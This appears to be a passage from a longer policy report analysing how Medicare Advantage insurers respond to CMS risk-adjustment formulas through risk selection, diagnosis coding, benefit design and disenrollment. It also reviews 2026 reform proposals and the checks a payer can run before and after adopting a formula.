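CMS fits its payment formula to records from traditional Medicare, where a diagnosis usually has little effect on what a doctor earns. Once the formula sets payments, insurers can profit by enrolling people it overpays for or by recording more diagnoses. If the formula counts past spending, insurers also have less reason to keep costs down. An audit of past data cannot measure these responses in advance, but Medicare's experience since 2004 shows where to look for them.

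### Choosing among the sick

Before 2004, Medicare's payments to private plans barely adjusted for illness, so plans profited most from healthy members. Brown, Duggan and colleagues argued in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* (2014) that the CMS-HCC model changed the form of risk selection without ending it. Sick people's costs vary much more than healthy people's, so the larger payments for sick members leave plans more room to find people who cost less than their risk scores predict.

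The example has three equally common types of people, one healthy and two with cancer, and measures costs in arbitrary units. Without risk adjustment, Medicare pays a plan the overall average of 8 for each person. With risk adjustment, it pays 5 for a healthy person and 9.5 for anyone with cancer. A plan can spend 1 per member, for instance on advertising, to attract only healthy people, or 2 per member to attract only one type of cancer patient.

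| | Medical cost | Profit without risk adjustment | Profit with risk adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Cancer in remission | 6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Cancer, in chemotherapy | 13 | −7 | −5.5 |

The plan switches from healthy people to patients in remission. Its members now look sicker, but Medicare overpays by 3.5 for each, up from 3. The result depends on how much costs vary within the cancer group. If the two types of patient cost 7 and 12, the overpayment falls to 2.5, so risk adjustment helps somewhat. In both cases, the plan avoids the patient in chemotherapy.

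To test the idea, Brown and colleagues used a survey of about 11,000 Medicare enrollees a year from 1994 to 2006, linked to their claims. They compared people who were about to join a private plan with people who stayed in traditional Medicare. For the years before the risk score formula existed, they calculated what people's scores would have been.

| People about to join a private plan, compared with those who stayed | Before 2004 | Change from 2004 |
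|---|---|---|
| Medicare spending in the previous year | $2,847 lower | $173 lower still (not statistically significant) |
| Risk score | 0.305 lower | 0.106 higher |
| Spending compared with people with the same risk score | About equal | More than $1,200 lower |

Private plans thus attracted people who had higher scores than earlier enrollees but cost no more. The estimates are based on only about 1,500 people who switched, but hospital records from 12 states also showed no significant change in the overall cost difference.

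One of the formula's categories combined breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, although breast cancer costs about $1,900 less per year to treat than prostate cancer. After 2003, women in this category became more likely to join private plans, but men did not. When the ten most common disease categories were split by sex, people joined more often in the groups that the formula overpaid for most. This pattern did not exist before 2004.

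Brown and colleagues also used deaths as a stand-in for cost, because private plans did not report their costs. Among people with the same risk score, private plan members were less likely to die, and the gap was larger after 2003. The researchers valued the increase at $317 per member per year. Some of the increase may reflect coding rather than selection, since the later scores include diagnoses that the plans recorded, and a member with an inflated score is healthier than the score suggests.

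Insurers could exploit V28, the current formula, in similar ways. As the audits showed, it overpays for people with four to six chronic conditions and high predicted costs, and underpays for people with ten or more conditions and low predicted costs. A plan that could attract the first group and discourage the second would have many sick members and still leave out the patients for whom the formula works worst.

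### Studies that found less selection

McWilliams, Hsu and Newhouse (2012) found more favorable results. People in private plans and traditional Medicare described their health and use of care differently in 2001–03, but most of these differences had narrowed substantially by 2006–07. Park, Basu and colleagues, in *Service-Level Selection*, also found that the formula made private plans less likely to avoid high-cost people.

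The studies disagree partly about what to measure. If plans replace healthy members with sick members who cost less than their scores predict, differences in health narrow but overpayment does not. The studies do conflict on use of care, where differences narrowed in one study and hardly changed in the other. Timing may explain some of this conflict, because Medicare was also raising its payments to plans, from about 104 percent of the cost of traditional Medicare in 2001–03 to 108 percent in 2004–06 and at least 113 percent in 2007–09. In the three-person example, raising every payment by 20 percent lets a plan earn 4.8 by accepting all three people, compared with 3.4 by accepting only the patient in remission, so the plan no longer gains by being selective.

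That explanation is incomplete, because MedPAC found in 2012 that selection among people with the same score was nearly as strong in 2007 and 2008 as Brown and colleagues had estimated. Medicare had also begun to limit when members could leave a plan during the year, so a narrowing after 2004 isn't necessarily due to the formula. There is good evidence that plans became more willing to enroll sick people, but much weaker evidence that payments for the people they enrolled became more accurate.

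### Copayments, drug lists and networks

Medicare plans must accept everyone who applies, so selection works mainly through what a plan offers. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that an insurer only needs to know that the formula underpays for people with a certain disease who care about a certain treatment, not which individuals are unprofitable. It can then offer that treatment poorly, or decline to contract with the doctors best known for it. If every insurer does this, none gains members at another's expense, but care for the disease gets worse everywhere, and doctors have less reason to become known for treating it well.

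A drug list works the same way. Suppose people who take a certain drug cost a plan $4,000 a year more than it receives for them. If the plan raises the copayment from $50 to $150 a month, it collects another $1,200 a year from each patient who stays and avoids a $4,000 loss on each who leaves. *Risk Selection, Risk Adjustment and Choice* cites research that raises concerns about selection in Medicare's drug coverage, mostly through people's choice of coverage level. For managed care, it identifies the provider network as the main concern, since a plan that contracts selectively can limit the services available to its members.

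A high copayment does not prove that a plan is trying to deter unprofitable patients. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) reports that in 2022 about 90 percent of members with kidney failure, in ordinary plans and plans for people who also have Medicaid, faced a 20 percent charge for dialysis, the highest allowed. Yet these patients had become profitable, with payments to plans rising from roughly equal to their medical costs in 2018 to 12 percent above them by 2023. The charge may instead reflect the price of dialysis, for which plans paid 22 percent more than traditional Medicare did. It is a better warning sign if, soon after a formula change, copayments rise for services used by patients for whom plans are newly underpaid, while other copayments stay the same.

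### Members who leave

A plan also gains when its unprofitable members return to traditional Medicare. The Incidental Economist's *Medicare Advantage’s favorable selection* summarizes a study by Morrisey and colleagues of people who switched between private plans and traditional Medicare from 1999 to 2008. In every year, people who left private plans cost much more in the following six months than people who had been in traditional Medicare all along. Brown and colleagues found that private plan members in poor health were the most likely to leave, and that good health was more strongly associated with satisfaction in private plans than in traditional Medicare. This may be because plans treat healthy members better, but it may also be because sick people dislike restricted networks.

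People with both Medicare and Medicaid, who are often in worse health, leave Medicare Advantage more often than other members. In *Trends in Cumulative Disenrollment in the Medicare Advantage Program, 2011-2020*, 5.8 percent of them had returned to traditional Medicare after one year and 13.6 percent after five, compared with 2.3 and 8.9 percent of other members. Balkan, Shroff and Meyers (2025) found in *Medicare Advantage Rapid Disenrollment Trends* that the share of people who joined a new plan in the fall and left it the next spring rose from 4 percent in 2017 to 12.2 percent in 2022, and reached 20 percent among people who also had Medicaid. Many of those who left may have moved to another private plan, so the increase doesn't show that plans are pushing costly members back to traditional Medicare.

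Low exit rates can mislead too, because seriously ill members may stay in a private plan that serves them badly if they cannot afford to leave. Traditional Medicare has no cap on what patients pay, so many people buy Medigap insurance to cover their share. In some states, insurers can charge sick applicants more for Medigap than they can afford. *Medigap-guaranteed issue associated with Medicare Advantage disenrollment for beneficiaries* (Liu, Pittman and colleagues, 2024) linked guaranteed access to Medigap with leaving private plans among people who received drugs administered by a doctor. An auditor should therefore compare exit rates within states that have the same Medigap rules.

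### Current estimates of selection

MedPAC projects that Medicare will pay $76 billion, or 14 percent, more for private plan members in 2026 than the same people would cost in traditional Medicare. It attributes $57 billion to favorable selection, meaning that members would have cost less than their risk scores predict even without the plan's involvement. Higher coding adds $22 billion, and other factors subtract about $3 billion.

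MedPAC measures selection mainly from people who switched from traditional Medicare, using their costs before the switch, and then extends the result to other members. It estimates that private plan members would have cost 9 percent less than predicted in 2023. It has found favorable selection among people with high as well as low risk scores, which fits Brown and colleagues' account. It found essentially none among patients with kidney failure, who have their own formulas.

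The extension to other members is the weakest step, because only about a third of private plan members switched from traditional Medicare. Nine employees of Humana, a large Medicare Advantage insurer, tried a different method in *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* (Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues, 2026). They used plans' own records of visits and services, called encounter data, for 1.4 million members. These records don't include prices, so the researchers applied traditional Medicare's prices. They found that, at younger ages, members who had not switched had higher costs relative to their scores than comparable switchers did.

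They estimate that selection raised payments by 4.9 to 5.8 percent in 2020–22, compared with 8.2 to 8.8 percent when they tried to replicate MedPAC's method. MedPAC's published figure for 2022 was 10 percent, so the replication was not exact. Their method also depends on fully separating patients' needs from the effects of plans' networks and approval rules, which they concede is impossible.

MedPAC cross-checks its findings against the plans' 2026 bids. Without selection and coding, those bids would imply that plans provide care for 28 percent less than traditional Medicare, but three recent studies put the actual savings at 12 to 16 percent. USC Schaeffer, a University of Southern California health policy center, defends MedPAC's findings against what it describes as an advocacy campaign to discredit them. Even the Humana estimate leaves substantial favorable selection, so the dispute is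 about its size.

### Do special plans show that sick members are profitable?

Some Medicare Advantage plans, called C-SNPs, admit only people with certain chronic diseases. Minemyer (2026), in *Focus on HMOs, C-SNPs*, names them as a focus of the market for 2027, and CMS has asked for public comment on their growth. Insurers are promoting these plans while cutting others to restore their margins, which suggests they don't expect to lose money on C-SNP members.

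A rough calculation shows how such members can be profitable even though V28 pays less for them than their care would cost in traditional Medicare. It uses costs and predictions from the CMS audit described earlier, raises payments by 4 percent to account for coding, and assumes that plans provide care for 15 percent less than traditional Medicare, in line with MedPAC's figures. It leaves out administrative costs and extra benefits.

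| Group | Cost in traditional Medicare | Payment with 4 percent added | Plan's cost after 15 percent savings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chronic conditions | $2,905 | $4,522 | $2,469 | +$2,053 |
| 4–6 chronic conditions | $8,337 | $9,100 | $7,086 | +$2,014 |
| 10 or more | $26,434 | $24,987 | $22,469 | +$2,518 |
| 10 or more, lowest tenth of predicted cost | $11,867 | $7,338 | $10,087 | −$2,749 |

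On these assumptions, people with ten or more conditions bring in more than healthy people. But if plans can save only 5 percent on their care, the gain turns into a loss of about $125 each. People with many conditions and low predicted costs lose the plan money in either case.

Growth in C-SNPs therefore suggests that many people with a qualifying disease are profitable, but it doesn't show that all high-need patients are. A plan for people with diabetes can profit from members who have few other illnesses, for whom V28 overpays by about a third. Medicare also pays these plans more for members who are new to Medicare. Some growth may have little to do with illness. Arnold Ventures, a US foundation, wants CMS to extend its "look-alike" policy to C-SNPs. That policy restricts plans that enroll mostly people with Medicaid but don't meet the rules for plans designed for them. To settle whether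 high-need patients are profitable for C-SNPs, CMS would need to publish these plans' payments and costs by number of chronic conditions and by difficulty with daily activities.

### Recording more diagnoses

MedPAC uses the example of an 80-year-old man to show how much a plan gains by recording more diagnoses under the 2022 formula. His age and sex bring in $6,726 a year and his diabetes $1,284, for a total of $8,010. If his plan also records vascular disease, the payment rises to $11,630. The 20 most common paid conditions in private plans are worth an average of about $3,400 a year each. Plans also receive extra payment when the number of recorded conditions reaches certain thresholds. In the version CMS proposed in 2018, a tenth condition added $2,669 to the payment for the condition itself for people aged 65 and over without Medicaid.

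Many of these diagnoses are real. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for procedures, so they leave out illnesses they have no financial reason to list. Private plans find such illnesses by searching charts and sending nurses to assess members at home. CMS estimates its weights from traditional Medicare's less complete records, so the weight for each recorded diagnosis includes some of the cost of treating unrecorded illnesses. A plan with fuller records therefore receives too much, even if every code is correct.

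To measure the effect, MedPAC assumes that people who match on age, sex, Medicaid status and whether they live in an institution are equally ill in both systems. It finds that coding raised private plans' risk scores by 17 percent in 2023 and 14 percent in 2024, and projects 10 percent for 2026. CMS's 5.9 percent deduction lowers the 2026 figure to about 4 percent. If private plan members were sicker than MedPAC assumes, these estimates would be too high.

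Other methods give similar or larger results. MedPAC cites studies that put the coding difference at 17.4 and 18.6 percent in 2021. Another study used laboratory results and medical records and found that diabetes was more common in private plans, but chronic kidney disease and obesity were not. Yet other research shows that these plans report stage 3 kidney disease 56 percent more often and obesity 96 percent more often. By contrast, Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo from the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at 1.5 to 2 percent.

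Overcoding can eventually hurt the sickest patients. Suppose 100 people have a serious disease and cost $12,000 more than others, so the payer adds $12,000 for each person with that diagnosis code. A plan then finds 100 people with a mild form, who cost $4,000 more, and records the same code for them. The plan gains $8,000 on each mild case. If the payer re-estimates the added payment from the plan's records, it falls to the two groups' average extra cost of $8,000, and the formula underpays the plan by $4,000 for each seriously ill person.

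V28 addresses the problem by dropping conditions that private plans coded far more often, such as angina, and by giving all three diabetes categories the same weight. MedPAC estimates that with V28 fully in force, the coding difference in 2024 would have been about 9 percent, compared with 18 percent under V24. *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* (Marr, Ryan and Meyers, 2026) found that V28 lowered average risk scores by 5.8 percent in 2021 data, with large differences between insurers. V28's changes also make it less accurate for some sick people, such as those with severe acute complications of diabetes. HMP Global Learning Network's *CMS Moves Toward Modernizing Medicare Risk Adjustment to Reduce Clinician Burden* adds that V28 may discourage doctors from detecting disease early.

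For 2027, CMS will exclude most diagnoses from chart reviews that plans have not linked to a visit. Home health assessments are a separate source of extra codes, and CMS lists excluding diagnoses from them as a research project. Pearl Health's *Cracking a $50 Billion Problem* cites a Commonwealth Fund estimate that chart reviews and health assessments together account for about half of the coding difference.

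A uniform deduction does not solve the problem, because plans differ so much in how many extra diagnoses they code. In 2024, 16 percent of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the deduction, while eight organizations had scores more than 20 percent above the level in traditional Medicare. MedPAC calculates that a deduction of 9.3 percent would offset the average extra coding for 2026, but it would further penalize the plans that add few codes. If one of these plans specializes in frail patients, the deduction adds to its existing shortfall. MedPAC prefers to remove the sources of extra codes first, use two years of diagnoses, and then deduct more from the plans that code the most.

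### Past spending as an input

Two people with the same diagnoses can differ greatly in how ill they are, and last year's spending is a clue to the difference. Including that spending in the model therefore improves predictions, but it also returns part of any spending to the plan a year later.

Suppose a formula adds 30 cents to next year's payment for every dollar spent this year. A plan could prevent a $10,000 hospital stay by assigning a nurse, whose $8,000 cost does not appear in claims. The plan would save $2,000 if the formula ignored past spending. But under this formula, the $10,000 drop in recorded spending would cut next year's payment by $3,000, leaving the plan $1,000 worse off. The payment cut does not apply to members who leave within the year, so the effect is strongest for patients who stay, including many with chronic illness.

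A regulator has to weigh this loss of efficiency against reduced risk selection. If including past spending removes a large shortfall for chronically ill people, a small reward for spending may be acceptable. A payer can limit the reward by using broad spending bands over several years, or by using past spending only to set a constraint, as the Dutch formula does.

A regression's weights show how much a plan would gain from raising each input, but in a neural network that gain can differ for every patient. The four-channel model of Morid and Sheng uses the cost of each day's claims as an input, and an extra $1,000 in claims might raise one patient's predicted cost by $50 and another's by $1,500. The plan would then profit from wasteful spending on the second patient. Removing the cost channel would not eliminate the problem, since the model also uses procedures and drugs, and a plan can influence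 both.

The payer can test how insurers and providers might respond by copying real patient records, making one change at a time, such as adding $1,000 of spending, a repeat scan or a diagnosis, and running the model again. It then compares the rise in payment with what the change would cost the plan. The payer should report the largest effects as well as the average, because insurers can run the same test to find them. The test would also show whether the model breaks CMS's rule that recording a diagnosis must never lower a payment.

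### The reform debate in 2026

In its September 2026 white paper, Duke-Margolis treats coding and inaccurate predictions as symptoms of a larger problem. Risk adjustment now affects how plans compete, design benefits and contract with providers, so Duke-Margolis argues that reform should start with a clear account of the system's purpose, not only with better prediction. Starting with the purpose makes sense for high-need patients, because better overall prediction does not guarantee that payments cover their costs.

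Duke-Margolis' earlier proposal, *Modernizing Medicare Risk Adjustment and Performance Measurement* (2024), was more specific about data. It would base payment on reliable clinical information that providers already use in care, instead of on claims from traditional Medicare. CMS also aims to use electronic health data, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Laboratory results and measures of function could reveal severity that diagnosis codes miss, and plans would find it harder to inflate a kidney test result than a diagnosis. Plans could still decide whom to test and how often, so the payment system needs a rule for missing results.

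Arnold Ventures (2026) says the current design rewards the plans with the best coding operations. It wants CMS to rely more on data that plans do not supply and to correct fully for coding. It also wants CMS to consider combining reinsurance with a "truncated" model, which limits the influence of extreme costs. Without reinsurance, plans would still bear those costs, as in MedPAC's simulation. Pearl Health reports that Medicare director Chris Klomp also wants to stop health plans from gaining a competitive advantage through risk adjustment.

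### Checks before adoption and signs afterward

A payer should fit a new formula to one year's data and test it on a later year. This reveals outdated weights but not how insurers will behave, since the later year also predates the formula. MedPAC's forecasts show how hard insurers' behavior is to predict. MedPAC expected V28 to lower the coding difference by 6.9 percentage points in 2024, partly because it assumed that plans would adapt quickly, but the actual reduction was 8.8 points. Introducing the formula a year earlier in some regions would give the payer a comparison group. CMS phased in V28 everywhere at once, but researchers could still compare the insurers whose scores fell most with those whose scores fell least.

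The test groups should include some that the designers did not use, such as groups defined by survey answers. The payer should also search for mispriced combinations, as described earlier, because insurers have a reason to do the same.

The payer also needs data from private plans. CMS is studying how to fit its formula to their encounter data, and the law keeps the minimum 5.9 percent deduction in place until CMS adopts a formula that uses private plans' diagnoses, costs and services. MedPAC warns that the records are incomplete. They also lack prices, but Bozzi and colleagues offer a partial solution by imputing them. In a test on people in traditional Medicare, the average imputed amount was off by 0.2 percent, and nearly 70 percent of the amounts were within 5 percent of the true figure. But if plans provide too little care to underpaid patients, a formula fitted to plan data will treat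 their low spending as low need, so the payer still needs to check it against results from traditional Medicare.

Every payment should have an explanation that a doctor or patient can follow, including how much each diagnosis added. Publishing the weights helps plans decide what to code, but secrecy would mainly disadvantage outsiders, because a large insurer can work out the weights from its own payments. For a model without fixed weights, the payer can publish the results of the one-change tests.

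After adoption, some warning signs appear within months and others take years:

| Sign | Possible response by insurers | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A newly paid diagnosis becomes much more common | More coding | Better detection of real illness |
| Copayments rise for services that underpaid groups use | Discouraging those patients | Higher prices for the services |
| Underpaid groups leave more often | Poorer service or coverage | New Medigap rules or plan closures |
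| Plans with many frail members close | Avoiding losses on them | A general retreat from the market |
| New members cost less than others with the same score | Selection | Healthy people's own preferences |

The total number of Medicare Advantage plans can barely change even when many members' plans end. Parduhn (2026), in *Here's how much insurers are cutting Medicare Advantage plans for 2027*, reports that the number of plans will fall only from 5,553 to 5,532. Yet in *More Than 4 Million Medicare Beneficiaries Will Have Their Medicare Advantage* (2026), KFF counts 3.1 million people in Medicare Advantage drug plans that will end in December 2026. To learn whether these closures reflect risk selection, CMS would have to compare the health and net compensation of members in the closing plans with those of members in plans that continue.

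The payer should also state in advance when it will revise the formula. For example, it could promise to re-estimate the weights if net compensation for any named high-need group is below −$1,000 per person two years in a row. As calculated earlier for the disabled patients in Utah, chance typically moves the average of a group of 10,000 by about $400. A group with no true shortfall would almost never trigger a revision, while one with a true shortfall of $2,000 would do so about 99 percent of the time. A true shortfall of exactly $1,000 would trigger one only about one time in four, so a payer that wants to detect shortfalls that size reliably needs a larger group or a threshold closer to zero.
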